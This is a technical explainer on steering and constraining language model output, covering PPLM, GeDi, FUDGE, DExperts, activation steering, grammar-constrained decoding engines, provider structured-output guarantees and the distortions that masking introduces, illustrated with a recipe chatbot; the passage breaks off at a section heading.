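*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that attaches a small classifier to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its scores. Before each token, the software calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the classifier's estimate most. It moves the stored activations a little in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and then the model computes its scores. These updates alone would soon produce unrealistic text, so PPLM also penalizes departures from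 the original probabilities and mixes some of those probabilities back in. In a test that used lists of topic words instead of the trained classifier, the share of passages that raters judged to be on topic rose from 11% to 47%, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5.

GeDi uses control codes in reverse. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a smaller model with one code for the wanted attribute and another for its opposite. At each step the small model runs once with each code, and each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the two codes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns these into the estimate:

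$$p(a \mid x_{<i}, w) = \frac{p(x_{<i}, w \mid a)}{p(x_{<i}, w \mid a) + p(x_{<i}, w \mid \bar{a})}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the opposite code. Two runs thus replace thousands. The comparison also cancels out what the two sets of training texts have in common, which eases a problem with ordinary control codes. A model trained on film reviews favors "cinematic" under both the positive and the negative code, so the word gains little from the steering.

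Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to read the beginning of a text and predict whether the finished text would have the attribute. They cut each labeled example after every token and gave all the resulting beginnings the label of the whole. Such a classifier can favor a word that merely prepares the way. Steered toward the topic of space, the model wrote of a "mysterious ship", which wasn't on the topic's word list but led naturally to "Earth", which was. In a harder test, the model had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right meter and rhyme and end the sentence there. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, and both PPLM and the unsteered model never did. (By the same strict checker, Shakespeare managed 45%.)

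DExperts does without a classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an "expert" model on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with its opposite, and multiplied the base model's probabilities by the ratio of theirs:

$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(w \mid x_{<i}) \left(\frac{p^{+}(w \mid x_{<i})}{p^{-}(w \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p^+$ is the expert's probability for the token, $p^-$ is the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the previous section's example, beginners' texts continued with "sauté" 1% of the time and experienced cooks' texts 9%. With $\alpha = 1$, the software would divide the probability of "sauté" by 9 before rescaling, and with $\alpha = 2$ by 81. Training the pair can take very little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one processor, DExperts reduced toxic output about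 as much as GeDi did.

| Method | What it needs from the main model | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Its activations and gradients | 3 to 10 rounds of updates |
| GeDi | Its token scores | Two runs of a smaller model |
| FUDGE | Its token scores | A light classifier, applied to the 200 most probable tokens |
| DExperts | Its token scores, or the top 100 of them | One run each of the expert and the anti-expert |

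The last three also need helper models that divide text into the same tokens as the main model. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter model alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. At those speeds, an 80-token cooking instruction would take about 5 seconds without steering, 8 with GeDi and over four minutes with PPLM. Hardware has improved since, but PPLM would still take about fifty times as long as the model alone. DExperts triples the computation if both helpers are as large as the main model.

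Liu, Sap and colleagues compared three of the systems and, in one test, included CTRL, the model with built-in control codes. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each harmless opening and counted how often at least one was toxic. To test sentiment control, they steered the text toward positive sentiment, starting from neutral openings and from openings that GPT-2, the unsteered model, always continued negatively.

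| System | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity in the toxicity test | Positive, from neutral openings | Positive, from negative openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 52% | 25 | 50% | 0% |
| CTRL | – | – | 62% | 19% |
| PPLM | 52% | 33 | 53% | 9% |
| GeDi | 22% | 60 | 86% | 27% |
| DExperts | 13% | 32 | 94% | 36% |

The sentiment scores somewhat overstate how well DExperts works, because its helper models and the classifier that scored its output were trained on the same collection of film reviews, though human raters also preferred its output. When given a negative opening, it produced a positive continuation only about a third of the time. A chatbot steered toward warmth would presumably have the same trouble when the user is angry.

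PPLM's failure to reduce toxicity here is odd, given that it cut GPT-2's toxicity rate on harmless openings from 48% to 17% in an earlier test listed in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). PPLM has many settings, which may explain part of the difference. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) found that without careful tuning, PPLM tends to write ungrammatical text or get stuck repeating itself.

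### How steering goes wrong

Too much weight produces nonsense, because the software picks tokens for the attribute whether or not they fit the sentence. As a baseline, Yang and Klein tried the simplest kind of weighted decoding, which adds a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. The output often ended up repeating the list. Raters gave it 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.2 for FUDGE. It also used fewer related words from outside the list than the unsteered model did. No single weight works for every attribute and model, so the builder has to find each one by trial.

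A steered model can also satisfy the classifier by changing the subject. Dathathri and colleagues show positive and negative continuations of "The chicken". The positive one praises a moist, perfectly cooked bird, while the negative one begins "The chickenpox epidemic may be over" and moves on to the flu, which is no use to someone who wanted a critical review of a chicken dish.

Features of single words don't capture the meaning of the sentence. In the worked example, the steering favors "boil" because it is the easiest of the three words, but a cream sauce that should only simmer may split if the user boils it. A classifier that reads the whole text could in principle detect this, but one more token usually changes its estimate very little, so the estimates for rival tokens are nearly equal and the steering has hardly any effect. Tsai and colleagues encountered this problem and controlled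 style better by scoring the next token alone. FUDGE's training on unfinished texts helps, but only as far as its classifier can predict the rest of the reply.

The chatbot also picks up the classifier's biases. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM, GeDi and other methods to GPT-2 and measured how much worse it became at predicting harmless tweets, again using perplexity. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities, using words like "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African-American English with White-aligned versions of the same tweets. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. The ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength.

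The cause is the classifiers' training data. People who label comments often mistake African-American English for rudeness, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so the classifier learns to treat the dialect and identity words as signs of toxicity. A cooking chatbot could have a similar problem. If the training texts for beginners were mostly about pasta and those for experienced cooks covered other cuisines, a classifier might rate "ghee" or "masa" as advanced, and the chatbot would steer beginners away from Indian and Mexican food.

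Automatic scores can hide this damage, since they often come from classifiers with the same biases. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the outputs of detoxified models. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that the scoring classifier still rated as very likely toxic were harmless. In one such model, trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". That model predicted text only about as well as a model a third its size, and the loss was greatest on text by and about marginalized groups. That model's results come from filtering the training data rather than from steering, but both methods use the same kind of classifier. Average ratings of grammar, clarity and consistency with the opening stayed within 4% of the original model's, so a builder who checks only averages would miss the harm to particular groups of users.

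Welbl and colleagues also tested filtering, which is much simpler than steering. The software wrote up to four continuations, stopped at the first that a separate classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic, and otherwise kept the best of the four. On harmless openings, this cut the rate of toxic output from 44% to 5%, while PPLM only cut it to 25%. Dathathri and colleagues' own results were similar. In their sentiment test, writing several samples and keeping the best one raised accuracy from 19% to 42%, slightly more than the 40% from steering a single sample, and combining the two methods raised it to 74%. Like steering, filtering inherits the classifier's biases, and it fails when the model rarely writes anything acceptable, but it never distorts a sentence midway.

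### Why prompting took over

All these systems were designed for models that could only continue a text. A model trained to follow instructions can simply be asked for a positive continuation, and Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested how well that works. They compared plain requests with FUDGE, DExperts, an improved version of DExperts called Air, and NeuroLogic, which tries out a likely continuation of each candidate token before choosing one. They left PPLM and GeDi out of the results. For most tasks, each method continued 50 openings, and three raters scored every output from 1 to 10. These are the scores for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B:

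| Task | Plain request | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | One human writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Positive tone | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| World news topic | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Sensationalism | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Excitement | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

The plain request did best each time, though the difference on sensationalism was negligible. The margins were mostly about half a point, and the human writer was Ashok, so it would be too strong to say that prompting "matches human performance". But the requests were unrefined single sentences, while the other methods needed extra models or a classifier. Current models follow instructions far better than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so prompting's lead on style has probably grown.

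The model did not reliably follow requests about form. It complied 78% of the time when asked for one to ten words, but only 12% of the time when asked for exactly five words, and never when asked for exactly two verbs. When exactly two sentences were required, NeuroLogic always produced them, while the model did so 92% of the time when asked. NeuroLogic was far worse than the prompted model at word counts.

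Prompting's advantage depends on instruction tuning. *UniDetox* (2025), a study of detoxification, tested a safety instruction on OPT, Falcon and LLaMA 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. It reports a limited effect on OPT and no effective detoxification of Falcon or LLaMA 2, along with much less varied text. DExperts worked better on some models than on others.

Prompts also need no labeled data, classifier or extra runs for each token, and they work on hosted models. Weighted decoding is still an option for people who run an open model themselves and want to adjust the strength of the effect gradually. For the recipe chatbot, a mild penalty on jargon would make sense, since the words are known and a slip does little harm.

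### Adding vectors to internal activations

Like PPLM, activation steering changes the model's activations, but it works out the change once in advance instead of before every token. The builder runs the model on prompts that bring out a behavior and on prompts that suppress it, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that points from one behavior toward the other. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of it at one layer, one of the stages of the model's computation:

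$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, v$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $v$ the vector scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ a constant that adjusts for the usual size of activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ the strength. The addition takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of side effects. The team defined 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, and built a steering vector for each in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behavior. The team then steered with each of those vectors at several strengths, all too low to make the text break down, and had another language model score every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

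Each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviors on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded a full point. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the effects don't come from merely disturbing the model. Steering tends to make the model either more expansive or terser overall, and this trade-off accounts for about 64% of the variation. A vector that shortens the recipe chatbot's messages would therefore probably also remove explanations, including the ones a beginner needs.

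Side effects are also asymmetric. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Builders sometimes check whether two vectors point in similar directions to see if one will disturb the other. This check can't detect these asymmetries, because the similarity is the same both ways, and it explained at most 23% of the measured effects. Similarity to the vector for refusing harmful requests didn't predict how steering changed refusals, so low similarity is not evidence of safety. Ong and colleagues' method, which estimates how a vector's effect spreads through the later layers, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged.

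Stronger steering damages the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes knowledge. It also concludes that steering is unsuitable for precise formatting. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered models often strayed from the user's request. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapses sooner when a vector amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. This held for six personas in two models, so making a chatbot less curt may be safer than making it more effusive. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes COAST, a method that looks for the least disruptive change that achieves a chosen amount of steering.

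Nearly all of these tests use a single prompt and a single reply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that earlier work had not tested steering over several turns. In a twenty-message cooking session, every steered reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a small early loss of coherence could grow over the conversation.

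## Restricting output to a grammar, a schema or a word list

Constrained decoding is the limiting case of weighted decoding in which forbidden tokens get zero probability. Under conditions that follow from how the method works, it can guarantee that the shop's software will be able to read every completed order form.

### The procedure

Suppose the recipe chatbot's software tracks the user's progress by asking the model for a short record, such as `{"step": 3, "done": false}`. The record must have exactly these two fields in this order, with a step number from 1 to 99 and then `true` or `false`.

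Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the rule into a finite-state machine, a set of states with arrows between them. Each arrow is labeled with a character, and the machine follows one arrow for every character it reads. A character breaks the rule if no arrow from the current state has that label, and text may end only in an accepting state. For this record, the machine is nearly a straight line from the opening brace to the closing one. It branches where the number may have a second digit and where the value may be `true` or `false`.

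The machine reads characters but the model writes tokens, so the software has to work out which tokens fit each state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives a formal definition. A state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and a token is valid if it leads to a live state:

$$A(q) = \{\, w : \mathrm{next}(q, w) \text{ is live} \,\}$$

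Here $A(q)$ is the set of tokens allowed in state $q$, and $\mathrm{next}(q, w)$ is the state that the machine reaches from $q$ by reading all the characters of token $w$. While the model writes, the software repeats four steps for each token:

1. It builds the mask $m$, which is 1 for every valid token in the current state and 0 for every other token.
2. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales them to add up to 100%: $\tilde{p}(w) = m(w)\,p(w) / \sum_v m(v)\,p(v)$.
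3. It draws a token from the new probabilities and adds it to the text.
4. It moves the machine to the state that this token leads to.

The marker that ends a text is valid only in an accepting state. This is how the procedure runs at three points in the record, with invented probabilities for the model:

| Text so far | What may follow | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"step": ` | A number from 1 to 99 | `3` 55%, `"` 25%, `three` 10%, `4` 10% | `3` 85%, `4` 15% |
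| `{"step": 3` | A second digit or a comma | `,` 70%, `}` 15%, `.` 10%, `0` 5% | `,` 93%, `0` 7% |
| `{"step": 3, "done": ` | `true` or `false` | `false` 45%, `"` 30%, `no` 20%, `true` 5% | `false` 90%, `true` 10% |

After the 3, the mask removes the closing brace because the record still lacks its second field. It keeps `0`, because 30 is a permitted step number, even if the recipe has only eight steps. After `"done": `, a fragment such as `fal` would also be valid, since it can still grow into `false`. (Masking doubles the probability of `true` in the last row, a kind of side effect that the next section takes up.)

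This procedure can't get stuck. A live state has, by definition, a path to an accepting state. *LLGuidance*, an account of a widely used masking engine by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, points out that a model's vocabulary includes every byte as a token, so the model can always take at least the first step along that path. Because the end marker is valid only in accepting states, any text that the model ends by itself obeys the rule, but nothing ensures that the model will end the text.

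Before 2023, programmers commonly built masks by testing the whole vocabulary against the rule at every step. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) do this work before the model starts writing. Their software runs every token through the machine from every state that can read it and stores the valid tokens for each state in an index. Building the mask at each step then takes only a lookup. Their example uses a rule for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask removes only `A`. If the model writes `.2`, only `42` and `1` remain, because a number can have only one decimal point.

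They also asked GPT-2 when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, the model wrote that he was born around 1895, near Paris, and rambled on. With a rule that required a year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, which fit the rule but was wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Nested structures and tokens that cross boundaries

A finite-state machine can't track unlimited nesting, because it has a fixed number of states. If a recipe can contain other recipes, the entry for lasagne might include one for a sauce, which includes one for a stock. When the model finishes the stock entry, the software has to keep track of the two braces that are still open.

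A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a pile of markers in which only the top one is accessible. It adds a marker for each opening brace or bracket and removes one for each that closes. A closing brace is valid only if the top marker belongs to an opening brace, and the text may end only when the stack is empty. Rules of this kind are called context-free grammars, and they cover JSON and the syntax of most programming languages. If the builder sets a maximum nesting depth, a finite-state machine is enough, but it needs a separate copy of its states for each level.

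Tokens make this harder because they don't line up with the grammar's symbols. A grammar describes JSON in terms of strings, commas, colons and braces, while a model's tokens reflect which characters often occur together. Moskal and colleagues show how Llama's vocabulary divides a 39-character piece of JSON into 12 tokens. One of them, `","`, ends one string, adds a comma and begins the next.

An engine that considers only tokens within a single symbol would mask `","` and make the model write the same characters as three separate tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* calls such tokens "bridge tokens" and shows that ignoring them makes a model write tokens it would probably not have chosen otherwise. But checking them properly takes work, because `","` is valid only if another string may follow, which can depend on the stack. In Willard and Louf's programming example, the token `oo(` follows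 `def f`. It completes the function name `foo` and opens a bracket, so the engine has to follow the grammar past the end of the name to check it.

### How engines compute masks quickly

According to Moskal and colleagues, a vocabulary typically has 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and an engine has only 0.1 to 10 milliseconds to produce each mask. The mask depends only on the text so far, so the server's main processor can compute it while the graphics processor runs the model. If the mask is ready before the model finishes, it adds almost no time.

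XGrammar, another widely used engine, sorts the tokens for each state in advance into those that are always valid, those that are never valid, and those whose validity depends on the stack. The last group is small, and only its tokens need checking while the model writes. The original version had to finish sorting before the model could start, which became a problem once developers began connecting models to dozens or hundreds of tools (other programs the model can call), each with its own schema.

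*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduced this delay by preparing many masks only when the model reaches the state that needs them, and by reusing parts that different schemas share. It also compresses repetition, so a list of up to a million items takes no longer to prepare than a short one. In the paper's tests on tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original version.

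llguidance, the engine that Moskal and colleagues describe, computes its masks during writing. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the vocabulary has twelve tokens (`a`, `ab`, `an`, `and`, `ant`, `1`, `10`, `103`, `108`, `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2`) and the rule allows only digits. The engine tests the character `a`, finds that it breaks the rule, and discards all five tokens that start with it. It finds `1`, `10`, `103` and `108` valid, then tests the `e` after `1` and discards the last three tokens together. Six tests settle twelve tokens. A simple machine for individual symbols handles nearly all the tests, and the engine needs the full grammar for only 0.1% to 1% of them.

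Moskal and colleagues measured llguidance at about 50 microseconds per mask, plus 2 milliseconds of preparation, on a demanding set of JSON schemas. The documentation for the more recent *llguidance 1.7.5* on docs.rs gives the same speed for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Li and colleagues, who develop the rival engine XGrammar-2, timed the older llguidance 1.2.0 at about 250 microseconds per token with one tool-calling format and over 1,000 with another. They report 126 microseconds for their own engine on real-world JSON schemas. Each team chose its own tests, so these figures don't show which engine is faster.

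Any of these speeds is fast enough for a single user. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 96 tokens per second for one request, or one about every 10 milliseconds. With 128 requests at once, it wrote 1,938 tokens per second in total, so each round of 128 tokens took about 66 milliseconds. Computing 128 masks one after another would take about 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each. At 1,000 microseconds each, it would take 128 milliseconds, longer than the round itself, and would delay the output. With XGrammar-2, requests took at most 6% longer than without constraints.

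Most of the recipe chatbot's output is conversation, and only an occasional order needs a form. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), an announcement from the open-source project behind the engine, describes how to combine the two. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger, a string that opens a form. The mask then enforces the schema until the form is complete, and the model can return to free text. MLC tested this on tool calls with four models of different sizes, and every call matched its schema. But the mask doesn't control when the model opens a form. It allows the model to write "I've ordered the butter" without producing the trigger, in which case no order is placed.

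### Banning and requiring words

Banning the word "simply" sounds easier than enforcing an order form, but a list of forbidden tokens won't do it, because the model can also write the word in pieces, such as "sim" and "ply". Forbidding the piece "ply" could also get in the way of "apply" and "multiply". The solution is again a machine that reads characters. It keeps track of how much of the word the text has spelled so far and masks any token that would complete it, so it no longer matters how the model divides the word. The builder has to list only the different spellings, including capitals. (A determined user could still get the model to write "s-i-m-p-l-y".)

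Short words cause a different problem. "Just" belongs on the list for the same reason as "simply", but banning those four letters everywhere would also block "adjust". A ban on only the separate word still lets the model write "just", because the text might continue as "justified". The mask then removes the space that should come next, so a model that was about to write "just add salt" has to extend the word into something like "justly". Here, it would be better to forbid "just" at the start of any word and give up "justified", which a cooking chatbot rarely needs.

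Such a ban is easier to write in some engines than in others. llguidance's patterns support negation, so a builder can write the rule as "any text that does not contain this word". MLC's format has a field for strings that free text must not contain. On hosted models, a builder can put the reply in a text field and give that field a pattern. But Anthropic's patterns don't support word boundaries or conditions on the surrounding text, the natural ways to write a ban, so checking the finished reply is usually simpler there.

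Requiring a word takes a state machine that records whether the word has appeared and keeps the end marker invalid until it has. Suppose every instruction to take something out of the oven must mention gloves. The model writes "Take the tray out." and would normally end there, but the end marker is blocked. It has to continue until it generates "gloves", which may add an odd sentence or take the reply to its token limit. The mask didn't steer the model toward the word earlier, because after every token it was still possible to add the word later.

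To write a natural sentence, the software has to account for how likely the required word is to appear, as well as whether it still can. The previous section's formula for combining a model with a classifier does this if the attribute is "contains the required word". It then multiplies the model's probability for the token by the chance that the required word will follow.

A mask replaces the second factor with 1 if the word is still possible and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the text so far is "Take the tray out", and the three candidates are a full stop, "of" and "with". The numbers are again invented:

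| Next token | Model's probability | Chance that "gloves" follows | With a mask | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| . | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| of | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| with | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

With planning, the model will probably write "with oven gloves" in the same sentence. The second factor is hard to estimate because the software can't go through every possible continuation. It can try out some continuations, as NeuroLogic does, or use a much simpler model, such as a hidden Markov model, trained to imitate the large one. A hidden Markov model predicts text from a limited set of hidden states, so the software can calculate exactly how likely that model is to satisfy the rule. The result is only an estimate for the large model. If a builder combines either approach with a mask, the guarantee comes from the mask, and the planning makes the text read better.

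Length limits have the same weakness. A grammar can count words, and the release notes for MLC's XGrammar 0.2.6 list token and character budgets among its new features. A rule that allows at most 59 words would give the recipe chatbot a hard limit. But if the model reaches the 59th word in the middle of "turn off the gas", the mask lets it add only a full stop, and the instruction is left unfinished.

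### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* states the guarantee precisely: if the response contains no refusal and did not stop early, it is valid JSON that matches the schema. Anthropic advertises its outputs as "always valid" near the top of its guide, but further down it promises compliance only "in most cases" and lists the exceptions. For both companies, the guarantee applies to outputs that the model completed, under a schema that the service supports. The main ways it can fail, and what the builder's software will see, are as follows:

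| What happens | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | The response has a separate refusal entry | The stop reason is "refusal" |
| The output reaches the token limit | The response has the status "incomplete" or the finish reason "length" | The stop reason is "max_tokens" |
| A content filter stops the output | The reason given is "content_filter" | Not listed |
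| A listed value has the wrong capitals | Not listed | No error or special stop reason |
| The schema uses an unsupported feature | An error | An error |

OpenAI lists the content filter under JSON mode, an older setting that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. In this mode, if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows blank space between its parts, so the mask doesn't block it, and the output can keep obeying the rule without ever finishing.

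Refusals on Anthropic's service are easy to miss. They arrive with the ordinary code for a successful request, so software that checks only for errors will try to read the refusal as a completed order form. Including a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning can itself cause a refusal. The exception for capitals is even easier to miss. If the shop's list has "Olive oil", the form may contain "Olive Oil", and software that looks for an exact match won't find the product. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitals when comparing these values. It also applies the grammar only to the model's direct output, so the model's hidden thinking is unconstrained, and tool calls need a separate strict setting.

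The services also differ in which schemas they accept. Google's *Structured outputs* guide lists only two limitations for its Gemini models. The models support a subset of the schema language, and the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. Google's earlier announcement, *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, introduced support for recursive schemas, which can contain themselves (for example, a recipe within a recipe).

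| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits on the length of a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Pattern for a text field | Yes | Simple patterns | Not listed |
| Recursion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can be empty ("null") | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
| Size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 20 strict tools, 180 seconds to compile | No figures given |

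Anthropic's limits come from the size of the compiled grammar. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the engine must allow for output with and without it. OpenAI's fine-tuned models support fewer features than its standard ones. The missing features include number limits, list lengths and patterns, so a builder who fine-tunes a model for a warmer tone could lose the cap on quantities in the order form.

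An unsupported feature is harder to notice when it doesn't cause an error. Databricks, which hosts models from several developers, notes that its services do not enforce limits on text length or the number of fields. A builder who adds such a limit and receives valid-looking forms may assume the service is enforcing it.

### How much of a schema engines enforce

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) is the main test of schema support. It tested six systems (Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp, XGrammar, OpenAI and Gemini) on 10,000 schemas from real use, measuring how efficiently they produced valid output, which kinds of constraint they covered, and how good the output was. It found gaps in the systems and "ample room for improvement".

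That test is almost two years old, and several of the systems have changed a lot since. Moskal and colleagues report that OpenAI had switched to llguidance by May 2025, which let it support more schema features. Google also later added support for recursion and number limits to Gemini. But the notes for MLC's preview of XGrammar 0.2.6 still list corrections to how it handles text patterns and minimum and maximum lengths.

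MLC's perfect result on tool calls is no substitute for a newer test of this kind, because it came from the simple and parallel parts of a tool-calling benchmark, whose schemas are presumably modest. Li and colleagues, who used *JSONSchemaBench* to measure speed, found that its schemas range from about 20 lines to more than 200,000.

Engines can also be too strict. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* found errors in the software behind several published papers. Some engines masked valid tokens, and some never finished preparing simple grammars. Masking too much is hard to detect because every finished form still matches the schema. For example, if an engine wrongly masked the letter "ñ", the recipe chatbot could never order jalapeños, and no check of its finished forms would show why. A builder can look for such errors by checking that the engine accepts forms known to be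 correct.

The connection between an engine and the software that runs the model can fail too. When Li and colleagues combined llguidance 1.2.0 with one version of the server program SGLang, a small Qwen model produced empty outputs and a Llama model drifted from English into other languages. These results come from a competitor and involve an old version, but they are a good reason to read some real outputs before relying on a new setup.

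### A valid order for the wrong product

Suppose a user mentioned a nut allergy at the start of the conversation and has now run out of sunflower oil. The model fills in this form:

`{"item": "walnut oil", "quantity": 1, "unit": "liter"}`

The form has the right three fields, a reasonable quantity and a product that the shop sells. It satisfies the schema, but acting on it could put the user in the hospital. Google tells developers to check the values in their own software because an output can match the schema and still be wrong in meaning.

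A narrower schema would prevent some mistakes. A maximum quantity stops an order for 40 kilograms of salt, although it has to depend on the unit, because 500 is reasonable for grams but not for kilograms. A fixed list of products stops the model from ordering something the shop doesn't sell. On OpenAI's service, such a list works only for a small shop, because a schema can contain at most 1,000 listed values.

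The software could leave every product with nuts off the list for this user, which would reduce the probability of walnut oil to zero. But it would have to record the allergy correctly and know what each product contains. If the shop's data omit the cashews in a jar of pesto, the pesto stays on the list. Each user's separate list would also need its own schema, and on Anthropic's service the first request with a new schema takes longer because the grammar has to compile.

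A schema can also push the model to make up an order the user never placed. OpenAI warns that the model will try to fill in the schema even when the user's message has nothing to do with it. If the software requires an order form and every valid form names a product, the model has to order something even when the user only asked what "simmer" means. The builder can allow an empty item so that "no order" is also a valid answer, but the mask does not guarantee that the model will produce it.

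## What restriction does to the rest of the answer

Masking removes invalid outputs, but it also changes how often the model picks one valid output over another. Researchers agree on this effect, which follows from applying the mask one token at a time, but disagree about whether requiring a format also makes a model reason worse.

### How masking can favor the wrong valid output

Suppose the user needs cream. The shop's product list includes "heavy cream" and "double chocolate cookies", but not "double cream", the British name for a similar product. The model has read many British recipes. It starts the item with "double" 90% of the time and with "heavy" 10% of the time. After "double" it nearly always continues with "cream", and it reaches a listed product only 1% of the time. After "heavy" it does so 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

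| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share of valid outputs | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| heavy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

If the model wrote freely and the software discarded every unlisted item, 91% of the remaining orders would be for heavy cream, but with a mask, 90% are for cookies. The mask allows both first tokens because each can still lead to a listed product, so the model picks "double" at its usual rate. The mask then removes "cream", leaving only "chocolate cookies".

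Two formulas show the difference. The model's own distribution over valid outputs is

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of all valid outputs, here 0.099. Masking instead produces

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_i Z_i(x_{<i})}$$

where $Z_i$ is the probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens at step $i$, before masking. The first formula divides every output by the same number, which preserves their proportions. The second divides the cookies by 0.01 and the cream by 0.9. Masking therefore favors the outputs that the model was least inclined to finish.

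Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, and about 90% of its strings did. They then added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With the mask, the share of strings ending with a 1 fell to 30%, because the model often began with 0 and then had to write four more zeros.

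### Why there is no exact fix in general

To sample correctly, the software would have to weight each candidate token $w$ by its future:

$$p(w \mid x_{<i}, \text{valid}) \propto p(w \mid x_{<i})\; c(x_{<i}, w)$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing without constraints from that point, would finish with a valid output. As in the oven-glove example, a mask treats any $c$ above zero as 1, so 0.01 and 0.9 count the same.

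Computing $c$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. A grammar alone would allow shortcuts because many continuations share the same structure, but a language model's probability for each token depends on every token before it. Each continuation therefore needs its own calculation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

Rejection sampling, which checks each finished output and retries until one passes, avoids the calculation and gives exactly the right distribution. It takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, or about ten in the cream example. For a long form with strict rules, it could take millions.

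Software can compute the correct distribution exactly for some simple rules. If the shop sells 50 products, the software can have the model score each complete name and then choose among the 50 totals. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) corrects the distribution exactly only for simple classes of grammar. The paper also covers speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model proposes tokens for a large one to accept or reject. It proves that this method, when combined with a grammar, samples from the same distorted distribution.

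### Approximate corrections

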